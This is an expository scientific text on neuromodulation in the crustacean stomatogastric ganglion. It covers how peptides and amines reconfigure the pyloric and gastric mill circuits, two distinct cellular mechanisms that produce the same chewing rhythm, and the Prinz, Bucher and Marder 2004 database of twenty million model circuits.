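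The current also differs slightly from cell to cell. It peaked between −50 and −40 millivolts in LP but near −20 in VD. Experiments with the dynamic clamp suggest that such differences matter. In this technique, a computer reads a neuron's voltage, calculates the current that an imaginary channel would pass at that voltage, and injects it through the electrode, repeating the cycle many times a second. Sharp and his colleagues used it to add an artificial proctolin current to LP and AB. The artificial current reproduced the effects of real proctolin well, but only when they matched the voltage of the peak to each neuron. This is stronger evidence than the recordings alone because it shows that the current is enough to produce much of the peptide's effect. The peptides may still have other actions, particularly on synapses.

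Two modulators can have different effects even when they activate I_MI in the same cell. *Convergent neuromodulation onto a network neuron can have divergent effects* examines this in a mathematical model of the chewing circuit, in which the projection neuron MCN1 and the hormone CCAP both activate I_MI in the LG neuron. MCN1's peptide release can vary within each chewing cycle, while CCAP is present in the blood throughout.

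Swensen and Marder also suggest that convergence protects the circuit from too much modulation. If twenty substances each opened their own channels in LP, a mixture of them might drive the cell far outside its working range. When several share one set of channels, their combined effect is limited.

### Three amines, one pacemaker

The amines work differently. In *Multiple mechanisms of bursting in a conditional bursting neuron*, Harris-Warrick and Flamm (1987) isolated the lobster's AB neuron from all synaptic input. The cell was silent in plain saline, but dopamine, serotonin and octopamine each made it fire bursts of a characteristic shape.

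A bursting neuron needs an inward current to start each burst and a slower process to end it. Sodium or calcium can carry the inward current, and Harris-Warrick and Flamm found that AB's bursts rely mainly on calcium under dopamine and on sodium under serotonin and octopamine. AB largely sets the circuit's frequency, and Harris-Warrick attributes the different speeds of the rhythm under the three amines to these differences in ionic mechanism.

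The killing experiments in the previous section could show that AB drives the kernel but not how, because AB has more than one mechanism for doing so. According to Harris-Warrick, all fourteen neurons of the lobster's pyloric circuit can burst without synaptic input under the right chemical conditions. Whether a neuron counts as a pacemaker or a follower depends partly on which modulators are present.

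### Neurons that change rhythm

Weimann, Meyrand and Marder showed in 1991 that many neurons in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion could fire in time with the pyloric rhythm, the gastric mill rhythm or both at once, and that the same neuron could switch from one to the other. Researchers had named the two circuits as though each neuron belonged to only one. A neuron is taking part in the pyloric rhythm if it bursts once per pyloric cycle, and in the gastric mill rhythm if it fires one long burst every ten seconds or so, together with the chewing neurons.

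Dickinson, Mecsas and Marder had reported a more drastic change in 1990. In the spiny lobster, RPCH merged the gastric mill rhythm with the rhythm of the cardiac sac, a chamber at the front of the stomach. The neurons of both circuits then produced one joint rhythm unlike either original. Synapses already connected the two circuits but were too weak to coordinate them, and the peptide merged the rhythms at least partly by strengthening these synapses.

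A recent study of LPG shows in more detail how such a switch works. In the crab, the two LPG neurons normally fire with the pyloric pacemaker, to which they are electrically coupled. The peptide Gly1-SIFamide, released by the projection neuron MCN5, makes them alternate between a series of short bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm and a single long burst in time with the gastric mill rhythm.

Gnanabharathi and colleagues tested how this affects the pyloric rhythm by cutting the ganglion off from its inputs and bathing it in the peptide. They also silenced LP, because MCN5 inhibits LP with a second transmitter that the bath lacked. They sorted every pyloric cycle over twenty minutes by which chewing neurons were active. Pyloric cycles were shorter than baseline during LPG's long bursts and longer during IC's long bursts, whether or not LG was also active.

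They traced the cause by removing neurons one at a time.

1. They killed both LPG neurons with dye and light, much as Miller and Selverston had killed AB and PD. The short pyloric cycles disappeared. LPG's long bursts had evidently been speeding up the pacemaker through the electrical synapses, even though those synapses pass current more easily in the other direction.
2. In other preparations they silenced chewing neurons by injecting current. LG's activity helped IC to burst, but only IC's bursts were necessary for the long pyloric cycles.
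3. With LPG dead, IC fired as before, yet the long cycles were gone as well.

The third result probably arose because IC inhibits LPG. This makes LPG's voltage more negative, so LPG draws current out of the pacemaker through the electrical synapses and delays its next burst. This was a surprise, because the obvious assumption was that IC slowed the pacemaker by a route that didn't involve LPG. If the explanation is right, the same two cells speed the pyloric rhythm up in one part of the chewing cycle and slow it down in another. It remains an inference, since nobody blocked the synapse from IC to LPG by itself.

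### Fed and unfed crabs

All these experiments kept the ganglion in saline, but in a living crab it is bathed in hemolymph, the crab's blood. Fickling, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, tested whether hemolymph affects the chewing rhythm that Gly1-SIFamide starts. They took hemolymph from crabs that had gone at least a day without food and from crabs that had eaten a few grams of fish an hour earlier. They isolated ganglia from other crabs, all unfed, and soaked each ganglion in hemolymph for fifteen minutes at a time in a small well around it.

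At 1 micromolar in saline, the peptide only occasionally started a full chewing rhythm. The same dose worked more often in hemolymph from unfed crabs, and more often still in hemolymph from fed ones. Hemolymph alone didn't start the rhythm. Ten times the dose in saline was about as effective as the original dose in hemolymph from unfed crabs.

Fickling and colleagues checked whether the hemolymph already contained some of the peptide, which would be the simplest explanation. Mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, detected no member of the SIFamide family in hemolymph from either group. They conclude that one or more other hormones, which they have yet to identify, make the peptide more effective. Fed hemolymph might contain more of these hormones, or less of something that opposes them.

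Repeated applications complicated this experiment. After a ganglion had received the weak dose of peptide in hemolymph, or the tenfold dose in saline, later applications started the rhythm less often, so the results depended partly on what each ganglion had received before. The weak dose in saline had no such after-effect. This pattern supports the main conclusion, since it is what one would expect if hemolymph makes a weak dose act like a strong one.

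### Three ways to switch one neuron

In 2013, Gutierrez, O'Leary and Marder used a computer model of five neurons to examine whether an experimenter who sees a neuron leave one rhythm and join another could work out which connection had changed.

Two of the neurons, f1 and f2, inhibit each other and alternate in a fast rhythm. Another two, s1 and s2, do the same in a slow rhythm. Each pair is a half-centre oscillator, like LG and Int1 in the chewing circuit. The fifth cell, the hub neuron, links the two pairs through inhibitory and electrical connections. *The Art of Grid Fields*, an article on navigation cells in the rodent brain that draws on the model, identifies the hub with the crab's IC neuron.

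The model has three adjustable synaptic strengths:

- g_synA, the inhibition that the hub receives from f1 and s1;
- g_el, the electrical coupling in the circuit;
- g_synB, the mutual inhibition within each pair.

At the starting values, the hub fires with the slow pair. Lowering g_synA, g_el or g_synB, with the other two at their starting values, moves it to the fast rhythm. The hub's voltage traces after these three changes are too similar for anyone to tell reliably which strength was lowered.

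None of the changes obviously favours the fast side. Lowering g_synA weakens the inhibition from f1 and s1 equally, but this can still shift the hub towards one side, because the hub's behaviour depends on when each current arrives and on the hub's voltage at that moment. The g_synB synapses do not contact the hub, but weakening them changes how the cells within each pair fire, which changes the input to the hub.

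This is degeneracy in the sense used earlier, because different mechanisms produce the same switch. If a modulatory peptide moves IC from one rhythm to the other and also weakens a synapse onto IC, the weakened synapse may be the cause, but the peptide may also have made two other changes that would each have been enough. The model doesn't show which of the three mechanisms a real crab uses, and its five cells simplify a ganglion with many more routes between the two circuits.

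### What the diagram still rules out

In 2013, Cornelia Bargmann, who studies the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and Eve Marder argued from such results that a wiring diagram establishes only the potential configurations of a circuit. The modulators present at a given moment determine which of these are available and how they behave.

Their simplest evidence comes from an experiment on two stomatogastric neurons with no synapses between them. Experimenters used the dynamic clamp to make each neuron inhibit the other, and the two alternated. Although the wiring diagram stayed the same, the period changed greatly when the experimenters varied either the strength of the artificial synapses or the amount, in one cell, of an inward membrane current that inhibition turns on.

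The worm provides a second line of evidence. Anatomists had mapped the wiring of its 302 neurons by 1986. Its tail touch sensors make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Killing cells with a laser showed that only one of those classes, which accounts for four of the synapses, is essential for the worm to move away from a touch on the tail. The number of synapses was therefore a poor guide to a connection's importance, and early guesses about how information flowed through the diagram were mostly wrong.

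But experimenters did use the worm diagram to choose which cells to kill, and it helped them find the sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons of the touch response. How informative a diagram of "only potential configurations" is depends on how many configurations it excludes.

Six types of neuron, as in the pyloric circuit, have 6 × 5 = 30 possible one-way connections between them. If each can be present or absent, there are 2^30 possible diagrams, or about a billion. Suppose a hypothetical diagram lists 12 connections and modulators can switch each one on or off. That leaves 2^12 = 4,096 configurations. The diagram rules out all but one in 262,144 of the possibilities, but thousands remain, even without counting changes in the strength of connections or in the neurons' own currents.

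The wiring diagram rules out some specific effects of modulators. A modulator that only changes the strength of a purely inhibitory synapse can silence it but can't make it excite the next cell, because a conductance can't fall below zero and the reversal potential doesn't change. Dopamine could reverse the effect of PD on IC only because the two cells also share an electrical synapse. A diagram that marks both inhibitory and electrical synapses therefore shows which pairs of neurons could undergo such a reversal. It also shows where one neuron could excite another indirectly, by inhibiting a third cell that inhibits the second.

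The wiring diagram probably helps most by showing the routes by which one neuron can affect another. Gnanabharathi and colleagues could explain how IC slows the pacemaker because they had a short list of paths from IC to the pacemaker. The diagram already included the path through LPG, and the peptide determined when that path carried a strong signal.

The wiring diagram also appears to rule out some activity that the circuit can produce. LPG is electrically coupled to the pacemaker, and in most conditions the two burst together. Under Gly1-SIFamide, however, LPG produces long bursts that the pacemaker doesn't share. Whether the coupling keeps them together depends on its strength relative to LPG's own currents, and the diagram includes neither.

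One neuron can also affect another when the wiring diagram shows no line between them. Modulators diffuse past the synapse where a neuron releases them, so they can act on cells without a connection that an electron microscope would show. Some synapses are functionally silent until a modulator strengthens them. Researchers mapped the stomatogastric connections by recording from pairs of cells, and a pair that showed no connection in plain saline might have shown one in the presence of a peptide. That risk is smaller for the crab than for most circuits because experimenters have since mapped its connections under several modulators.

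## Two chewing circuits that produce the same rhythm in one animal

Besides making one wiring diagram produce many rhythms, modulators can make it produce the same rhythm in two ways. Powell and colleagues count ten known ways of generating the crab's gastric mill rhythm, eight of which give distinct patterns. The other two, stimulating the projection neuron MCN1 and bathing the ganglion in the peptide CabPK (*Cancer borealis* pyrokinin), give the same pattern.

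Saideman, Blitz and Nusbaum compared these two rhythms in 2007. A chewing cycle consists of protraction, which lasts as long as the LG burst, and retraction, the interval between LG bursts, when Int1 is active. *Distinct Circuit States Enable State-dependent Flexibility in a Rhythm Generating Network* (Rodriguez, 2014), a doctoral thesis from Nusbaum's laboratory, summarises the similarities they found. Protraction lasted equally long in both rhythms, as did retraction, so the period was the same too. Each neuron they measured had the same firing rate and activity pattern in both rhythms, and most phase relationships agreed. Neither method activated the GM neurons or the AM motor neuron, which other ways of starting the rhythm do activate.

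By the usual standard in this field, the two circuits produce the same output, though a very careful recording might distinguish their rhythms.

The experiments are good evidence that the ganglion can produce this rhythm with two circuits, but weaker evidence that a feeding crab uses both, because they compared the effect of a neuron with the effect of bathing the ganglion in a peptide, CabPK. Antibodies had located CabPK in two or three projection neurons, but by 2014 nobody had identified those neurons by recording from them. Nor could anyone stimulate them alone, because their axons share nerves with nearly all of the 15 to 20 projection neurons that run from the commissural ganglia to the stomatogastric ganglion. Experimenters therefore added the peptide to the saline, at 0.1 micromolar or more. Bathing the ganglion in proctolin had earlier reproduced the effect of one proctolin-releasing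 neuron on the pyloric rhythm, but bathing a ganglion in a peptide does not always match the effect of a neuron so closely.

### Telling the circuits apart

In both versions, LG and Int1 inhibit each other and are necessary for the rhythm. To find the differences, Saideman, Blitz and Nusbaum had to find out which other neurons and synapses each version needed.

The clearest difference was the role of AB's inhibition of Int1. The CabPK rhythm requires this inhibition, while the MCN1 rhythm continues without it, although its period changes. DG also influences the CabPK rhythm but not the MCN1 rhythm. The CabPK rhythm does not require MCN1, so CabPK doesn't work by exciting MCN1.

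Every crab has all of these neurons and synapses, so the wiring diagram is the same in both cases. The modulator determines which neurons and synapses the rhythm depends on.

### How the MCN1 version works

Before any modulator arrives, Int1 fires spontaneously at about ten spikes a second, and each spike slightly lowers LG's voltage. AB interrupts Int1 once per pyloric cycle, which lets LG's voltage recover a little, but LG stays silent.

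MCN1 excites both neurons. *Parallel Regulation of a Modulator-Activated Current via Distinct Dynamics Underlies Comodulation* (DeLong, Kirby and colleagues, 2009) describes a fast excitation through the transmitter GABA and a slow one through the peptide CabTRP. The slow excitation drives the cycle.

1. MCN1 fires steadily and releases CabTRP, which activates I_MI in LG. This is the inward current that several peptides share.
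2. I_MI builds up over several seconds. Each time AB interrupts Int1, LG's voltage peaks a little higher than the time before.
3. At one of these peaks LG crosses its threshold and bursts. It silences Int1, and protraction begins.
4. LG also inhibits the endings of MCN1's axon inside the ganglion. MCN1 keeps firing, but its endings release less peptide.
5. I_MI decays until it can no longer sustain the burst. LG stops, Int1 resumes firing, and MCN1's endings start releasing peptide again.

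MCN1 therefore both starts the rhythm and forms part of the circuit that generates it. MCN1 fires steadily, but its output becomes rhythmic at its endings because the neuron it excites inhibits them. Recordings of MCN1's spikes further up the nerve would not show this rhythm.

### How the CabPK version works

CabPK also activates I_MI in LG, but LG can't reduce this current because the peptide is in the bath and isn't released from an axon terminal that LG inhibits. Another mechanism must therefore end each burst and start the next.

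Rodriguez, Blitz and Nusbaum (2013), in *Convergent Rhythm Generation from Divergent Cellular Mechanisms*, looked for it with a voltage clamp. They blocked spikes, inhibitory glutamate synapses and some potassium currents, then measured LG's currents with and without CabPK and took the difference. Besides I_MI, they found a slow, transient inward current that they named I_Trans-LTS. It switches on when LG's voltage rises, shuts off by itself within the burst, and becomes available again only after LG has spent time at a more negative voltage. To measure that recovery, they held LG at −80 millivolts for 1 to 13 seconds and then stepped it to −40.

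The CabPK cycle runs as follows.

1. CabPK keeps I_MI switched on. This raises LG's voltage, but not as far as threshold.
2. While Int1 fires, it holds LG at a more negative voltage, and I_Trans-LTS slowly recovers.
3. AB interrupts Int1, and LG's voltage rises. If enough I_Trans-LTS has recovered, the rise switches it on and LG fires a rebound burst.
4. LG silences Int1 while I_Trans-LTS gradually shuts off.
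5. The burst ends, Int1 resumes and the recovery begins again.

This explains why only the CabPK version needs AB. A rebound burst can begin only when LG is released from inhibition, and AB releases it by interrupting Int1. In the MCN1 version, I_MI can eventually grow large enough for LG to overcome the inhibition without AB.

I_MI is "always on" in the CabPK version only in the sense that the peptide is always present. The current still varies with LG's voltage. Rodriguez and colleagues built an artificial I_MI whose conductance follows the curve given earlier for the LP neuron's potassium currents, with V_half at −42 millivolts, k at 5 millivolts and a reversal potential of 0. They used maximal conductances between 50 and 200 nanosiemens. With 100 nanosiemens, the current at −60 millivolts is

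I = 100 / (1 + exp(18/5)) × (−60) ≈ 2.7 nS × (−60 mV) ≈ −0.16 nanoamperes

At −45 millivolts the same formula gives about −1.6 nanoamperes. I_MI is therefore small while Int1 inhibits LG. It grows about tenfold as LG approaches threshold, where it helps I_Trans-LTS start a burst.

Rodriguez and colleagues used the dynamic clamp, which can add or subtract a current, to test whether the CabPK rhythm depends on I_MI and I_Trans-LTS. Injecting the opposite of a current leaves its channels open but cancels their effect. Cancelling either current this way suppressed a CabPK rhythm that was already running. When they instead injected artificial versions of both currents into LG, together with artificial inhibition from Int1, LG produced bursts like those of the chewing rhythm, with timing in the range that the real peptide produces.

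These are strong tests because they worked in both directions in living neurons. But they depend on the artificial currents closely matching the real ones, and an electrode in the cell body injects current some distance from the fine branches where the real currents flow. A computer model of LG, Int1 and AB supported the same conclusion, since removing either current stopped its rhythm.

I_MI sets the timing in one version of the circuit. In the CabPK version, I_Trans-LTS sets the timing and I_MI provides steady support. A researcher who saw identical rhythms and found I_MI in LG under both conditions could easily have concluded that the mechanism was the same.

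### A hormone and a sensory neuron

Powell, Marder and Nusbaum (2021) tested whether the two circuits would still behave alike when disturbed by the hormone CCAP or by activity in GPR, the stretch-sensitive neuron. A crab's stomach could plausibly encounter either disturbance.

Rodriguez had made the same comparison in his thesis. CCAP slowed the MCN1 rhythm by lengthening protraction without changing retraction, as Kirby and Nusbaum had found in 2007. CCAP sped up the CabPK rhythm by shortening retraction. GPR slowed both rhythms by lengthening retraction.

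| | MCN1 version | CabPK version |
|---|---|---|
| What times the LG burst | build-up and decay of I_MI | recovery and shut-off of I_Trans-LTS |
| AB's inhibition of Int1 | changes the period | necessary |
| DG | no influence on the rhythm | influences the rhythm |
| Response to CCAP | slower, longer protraction | faster, shorter retraction |
| Response to GPR | slower, longer retraction | slower, longer retraction |

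CCAP had opposite effects on the period even though it activates the same current, I_MI, in the same neuron, LG, in both versions. A simple calculation shows how this could lengthen protraction in the MCN1 version. Suppose the LG burst ends when the total I_MI conductance falls to a level θ. MCN1's share starts at g₀ and decays with time constant τ, while CCAP adds a constant amount c, because LG cannot reduce a hormone in the blood. The burst then lasts

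T = τ ln(g₀ / (θ − c))

With made-up values of g₀ = 100 nanosiemens, θ = 40 nanosiemens and τ = 3 seconds, the burst lasts about 2.7 seconds without the hormone CCAP and about 4.2 seconds if CCAP adds 15 nanosiemens.

In the CabPK version, I_Trans-LTS ends the burst, so a little more I_MI need not prolong it much. The extra current could instead bring LG closer to threshold during retraction, so that a rebound starts after less recovery. That fits the result, but one might also expect the extra current to shorten retraction in the MCN1 version, where CCAP did not. It would have been hard to predict both responses knowing only which current the hormone activates.

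GPR has the same effect on both rhythms but acts through different synapses. Rodriguez found that its effect on the CabPK rhythm didn't depend on DG's activity, even though GPR excites DG and DG influences that rhythm. In his computer model of the CabPK circuit, GPR lengthened retraction even when it only inhibited LG or only excited Int1. Serotonin, which GPR releases, also lengthened retraction when he applied it locally in the real ganglion. In the model, stimulating GPR during protraction shortened that phase.

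Nusbaum supervised the thesis and co-wrote the 2021 study, so the two are not independent confirmations. However, the 2021 study combined recordings from his laboratory and Marder's, and the files are public for reanalysis in Marder Lab's *CabPK and MCN1 data*.

### Choosing a disturbance

A researcher with only a normal recording of the chewing rhythm could not tell which circuit was running. Adding CCAP would distinguish these two candidates, because it lengthens protraction in the MCN1 version and shortens retraction in the CabPK version. Stimulating GPR would not help and would probably mislead the researcher, because two circuits that match at rest and also respond alike to a natural stimulus look even more like one circuit.

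If two preparations with matching output respond differently to the same disturbance, their mechanisms must differ in some way, but they may still differ if the responses match. Knowing where a disturbance acts is not enough to predict its effect. CCAP acts on the same target in both circuits but affects them differently, while GPR acts through different routes and has the same effect on both. Powell, Marder and Nusbaum therefore advise caution in predicting a circuit's response when its physiology is poorly known. Even in this ganglion, the test that could distinguish the circuits was easier to recognise after experimenters had worked out both mechanisms.

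Paclet and Duprat (2026) base a definition of degeneracy on this case in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, a conceptual preprint on motor control. They call components degenerate if their outputs match under the conditions where the match was first found but differ under others. They object to defining degeneracy by differences in structure because no two biological components are exactly alike, so nearly everything would qualify. Under their definition, listing circuits that produce the same rhythm cannot show that the circuits are degenerate. Researchers also have to disturb the circuits to see whether their outputs then differ.

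They conclude that the two chewing circuits are degenerate under the hormone and redundant under the sensory input. In their view, whether a system is degenerate depends on the output and the disturbance, much as a substance's solubility depends on the solvent.

Requiring a disturbance seems right, and it is stricter than the usual practice of counting solutions. Calling the circuits redundant under GPR is less convincing. Paclet and Duprat suggest that a disturbance can leave two circuits alike if it doesn't target the mechanisms that differ, but GPR acts through different synapses in the two versions. Its effects match, but they could diverge if a modulator weakened the synapses that only one version uses. Redundancy also normally implies that the components fail together, whereas losing AB's inhibition of Int1 stops one of these rhythms and spares the other. By the structural definition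 used earlier, the pair is degenerate in both tests, and GPR is a poor way to detect that.

Paclet and Duprat also point out that these experiments used a ganglion isolated from the stomach. In a living crab, GPR fires when the stomach muscles stretch, and that stretch depends partly on the chewing rhythm. The experimenters stimulated GPR themselves, so small differences between the two motor patterns could not change the feedback and grow.

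## Twenty million model circuits, 2004

Two crabs could also have the same version of a circuit with different amounts of each conductance. Researchers usually treated such differences as experimental noise. They measured each conductance in several animals, took the mean, and built one model from the means.

### Why the average neuron misfired

Suppose a neuron has two adjustable conductances, g1 and g2, and fires correctly only when g1 × g2 is close to 4. An animal with g1 = 1 and g2 = 4 has a working neuron, and so does an animal with g1 = 4 and g2 = 1. The mean of the two is g1 = 2.5 and g2 = 2.5, which gives a product of 6.25, so a neuron built from the mean fails. Measuring more animals of both kinds in equal numbers wouldn't help, because the mean would stay the same.

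Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found the same problem in a realistic model of a single neuron. They made 2,000 versions of the model, drawing a random value for each of its five voltage-dependent conductances from a wide range. In 164 of these versions, each slow upswing in voltage carried exactly one spike. Golowasch and colleagues treated these 164 as if they were recordings of the same identified neuron in 164 animals. They averaged each conductance across the set, but a model neuron with the average values fired three spikes per burst instead of one.

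Two of the five conductances explain most of this. A sodium conductance, g_Na, produces the rapid rise of each spike, and a potassium conductance, g_Kd, brings the voltage back down so that another spike can follow. A second spike in the same burst needs plenty of both, so a neuron fires only one spike if either conductance is low. The table gives three of the one-spike neurons and the average, in millisiemens per square centimetre of membrane.

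| Neuron | g_Na | g_Kd | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Second example | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Third example | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

On a graph of g_Na against g_Kd, the one-spike neurons form an L, with one arm along each axis. Their average falls between the arms, where both conductances are large enough to produce more than one spike.

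Staying close to the average didn't help much either. Golowasch and colleagues built 500 more model neurons with conductances within about one standard deviation of the mean, accounting for how the conductances varied together. Only 28% fired one spike per burst. A modeller who started from the mean and adjusted each value within its measured spread would therefore be searching a region where most neurons don't fire this way.

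In the 164 neurons, g_Na mostly had low values with a tail of higher ones, and so did g_Kd, with no sign of two separate groups. The L appears only when both values are known for the same cell. Many experiments lost this information by measuring one current in one set of animals and another current in a different set.

Averaging sometimes works. When Golowasch and colleagues averaged the two-spike bursters, they got a two-spike burster, and the same held for the neurons with more spikes. They did not know how often averaging fails in biology but suspected that it fails more often than people think.

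### From one good model to a database

Modellers who couldn't rely on averages usually tuned by hand. They adjusted the conductances until the voltage looked right and then published that one parameter set, so readers couldn't tell how many other sets would have worked as well.

In 2003, Prinz, Billimoria and Marder simulated a model neuron with every combination of six values for each of its eight conductances. This gave 6^8 = 1,679,616 versions of the neuron. They stored the behavior of each one so that a researcher could look up, for example, every version that bursts once every 1.5 seconds.

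The same approach would not work for a whole circuit. Three neurons with eight conductances each, joined by seven synapses, have 31 adjustable numbers, and testing six values for each would require about 10^24 circuits. So in their 2004 study of the pyloric circuit, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder took a few model neurons from the 2003 database and varied mainly the synapses between them.

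### Building the circuits

The model circuit has three cells. One stands for the whole pacemaker kernel, one for LP, and one for all the PY neurons.

The model pacemaker had to burst on its own every 1 to 2 seconds, with each burst lasting 0.5 to 0.75 seconds, and share several other properties with the real pacemaker kernel. Nine neurons in the database qualified, and Prinz and colleagues chose five that differed as much as possible. For LP and PY, they looked for neurons that were silent or fired slowly without input and that produced a proper rebound burst after inhibition. An LP model had to rebound within 250 milliseconds of a weak test inhibition, while a PY model had to take 300 to 500 milliseconds. They picked five of the 31 LP candidates and six of the 57 PY candidates, again for variety.

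The kernel inhibits LP through a fast and a slow synapse, and PY through another such pair. This keeps the distinction between AB's glutamate and PD's acetylcholine, which Hartline's simulation of 1979 had lost, even though the two cells are again merged into one. LP also inhibits the kernel and PY, and PY inhibits LP. The current through each of the seven synapses is

I = g_s × s × (V − E)

where g_s is the strength of the synapse, V is the voltage of the receiving cell, and E is −70 millivolts for the fast synapses and −80 for the slow ones. The number s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the sending cell has switched the synapse on. It moves towards a target that depends smoothly on the sending cell's voltage, about 0.05 at −50 millivolts, 0.5 at −35 and 0.95 at −20. When the sending cell falls silent, s decays with a time constant of about 40 milliseconds at a fast synapse and 100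 at a slow one. Inhibition thus takes about 92 milliseconds to fall to a tenth of its value at a fast synapse and about 230 at a slow one.

Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens. At 0 the synapse is absent, and at 100 it holds the receiving cell close to E for as long as the inhibition lasts. The three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1. The number of circuits is then

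5^4 × 6^3 = 135,000 sets of synapses

5 × 5 × 6 = 150 trios of neurons

135,000 × 150 = 20,250,000 circuits

Simulating and sorting them took a cluster of computers several months.

### What counted as a pyloric rhythm

Prinz and colleagues first used a loose test. They called a circuit pyloric-like if, in every cycle, the kernel stopped firing before LP started, LP started before PY, and LP stopped before PY.

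For a stricter test, they used recordings from 99 American lobsters, *Homarus americanus*. They measured fifteen features of each rhythm and required a model circuit to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' mean on every one. Nine of the features can be calculated from the other six, as sums or as fractions of the period.

| Feature | Lobster mean (s) | Accepted range (s) |
|---|---|---|
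| Cycle period | 1.509 | 0.952 to 2.067 |
| PD burst | 0.582 | 0.317 to 0.847 |
| LP burst | 0.399 | 0.172 to 0.625 |
| PY burst | 0.530 | 0.230 to 0.830 |
| Gap from end of PD to start of LP | 0.221 | 0.004 to 0.439 |
| Gap from end of LP to start of PY | −0.061 | −0.181 to 0.059 |

The negative gap means that PY usually starts a little before LP has finished.

These ranges are fairly loose. The longest accepted LP burst is more than three times as long as the shortest, and a circuit could pass with a combination of values that no single lobster showed. If the strict test had been the only one, a sceptic could have argued that different circuits passed because they produced noticeably different rhythms.

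### Results

Of the 20,250,000 circuits, 4,047,375 were pyloric-like, or 20%. Of these, 452,516 also met all fifteen criteria, which is 2.2% of the total.

Circuits failed in many ways. In some, LP fired steadily while the other two cells were silent. In others, PY burst only on every second cycle, or the bursts were irregular. Some circuits produced three clean bursts, but with PY before LP. Prinz and colleagues could explain the reversed order from the synapses alone in two of these, where the kernel inhibited LP mainly through the slow synapse and PY mainly through the fast one, so PY recovered first. For many other circuits they saw no obvious explanation. Five circuits with identical synapses but different neurons each produced a different pattern of activity.

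The circuits that passed differed widely. Each of the 150 trios of neurons could produce a pyloric rhythm with at least one set of synapses, and six of the seven synapses took every value on the grid, from absent to very strong. In one pair of circuits with very similar voltage traces, every conductance that Prinz and colleagues compared differed by a factor of three or more.

To see whether this variety came only from generous criteria, they picked one fast, one medium and one slow circuit, and collected all the circuits that differed from each by less than 10% on all fifteen features. They found 534 matches for the fast circuit, 633 for the medium one and 207 for the slow one. Within each group, most synapses still ranged over the whole grid. This supports the main claim much more strongly than the figure of 452,516 does, because circuits in the same group have nearly the same output.

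The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits that passed, and never stronger than 30. This is probably because PY normally starts firing while LP is still active, or very soon after it stops, and a strong synapse from LP would keep PY from firing that early. Miller and Selverston had reported in 1982 that this synapse is also weak in living lobsters.

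Other synapses varied widely in strength, but certain strengths were often more common. The kernel tended to inhibit LP through a strong fast synapse and a weak slow one. Its slow synapse onto PY tended to be strong, while the fast one was equally likely to have any of the six values. Experiments had found a similar arrangement in the ganglion, where it helps LP recover before PY. The synapse from PY to LP tended to be strong, as it is in the animal. Prinz and colleagues hadn't chosen synapse strengths to match these experiments, so the agreement is a fair check on the model.

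### How different were the neurons?

The neurons provide weaker evidence than the synapses. Prinz and colleagues selected the models so that every LP model recovered from the test inhibition sooner than every PY model. This difference helps LP fire before PY, and all 150 trios had it before the search began. It would have been more surprising if some trio had failed with all 135,000 sets of synapses.

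The published conductances also show that the LP models did not vary freely. All five have the same sodium conductance, and a slow calcium conductance and two potassium conductances rise together.

| LP model | Slow calcium | A-type potassium | Delayed-rectifier potassium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 and 5 | 6 | 30 | 50 |
| 1 | 8 | 40 | 75 |
| 3 | 10 | 50 | 100 |

Across the five models, the slow calcium conductance varies by a factor of 2.5, but in this set its value determines the other two conductances. Five neurons on a coarse grid are too few to establish a rule, but they illustrate Prinz and colleagues' more general conclusion that the output depends on the balance among the conductances. Listing a permitted range for each conductance would describe these neurons badly, for the same reason that an average described the one-spike bursters badly.

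The pacemaker models also limited how fast the circuits ran. Alone, the five models burst every 1.46 to 1.64 seconds, and no circuit that passed ran faster than its own pacemaker. The search therefore didn't reproduce the quicker lobster rhythms, although it accepted periods as short as 0.95 seconds. The fast, medium and slow groups each used different pacemaker models, which shows that the period depends mostly on the pacemaker.

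### Simplifications

Prinz and colleagues called their circuits semi-realistic and said they aimed to find out how tightly a circuit needs tuning, rather than to study the pyloric rhythm for its own sake. They left out two cell types, VD and IC, and used one model neuron to represent the five to eight PY neurons. The model has no electrical synapses between its cells, although LP and PY share one in the animal.

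Each model neuron is also a single compartment, with one voltage throughout. Real neurons have long branches, with channels and synapses in different places. This simplification can affect which conductances seem to compensate for each other. *Using Multi-Compartment Ensemble Modeling As an Investigative Tool of Spatially Distributed Biophysical Balances* reports that two currents in models of a rodent brain cell were correlated only when the channels for one of them were spread over both the cell body and its branches.

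The percentages depend on the spacing of the grid. Neighbouring strengths differ by a factor of about three, so three of the six values for the LP-to-PY synapse lie at or below 3 nanosiemens, where nearly all the successes were. If the six values had been 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 nanosiemens, only one would have been in that range, and the pass rate might have dropped from 2.2% to less than 1% because of this synapse alone. So 2.2% is the share of grid points that passed, not the chance that a randomly assembled ganglion would work. The coarse grid also can't show whether changes smaller than its spacing would break a circuit.

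A single parameter set can also have more than one stable activity. A neuron may burst or stay silent with the same conductances, depending on where it starts, and *High Prevalence of Multistability of Rest States and Bursting in a Database of a Model Neuron* describes this as a difficulty for databases of this kind. Prinz and colleagues started each neuron from one saved state, so a circuit they counted as pyloric might have had a second activity that they never saw.

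Later searches relaxed some of these limits. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* varies all 31 parameters of the model circuit. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* replaces the grid with a program that tries to minimise a score.

### "Models wagging the dog"

In 2007, Nowotny, Szucs and two colleagues published a reply, *Models wagging the dog*. One of the two was Allen Selverston, who had complained in 1980 that models of these circuits made too many assumptions. The four took the main conclusion of the 2004 study to be that animals build their circuits with widely varying parameters. They argued from their own experiments and models that this was still an open question, and they doubted that a database was a suitable way to answer it. A statement accompanying the article in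 the University of Sussex repository more bluntly calls the opposite view "a dangerous misunderstanding in the field".

Prinz and colleagues had been more careful than this implies. They wrote that there *could* be considerable variation between animals. *Multiple routes to similar network output*, Hooper's (2004) commentary in the same journal, likewise presented the result as something modelling suggests. But Prinz and colleagues also drew a general conclusion about biological networks, including chemical signalling inside cells, and a reader could easily have come away with the stronger claim.

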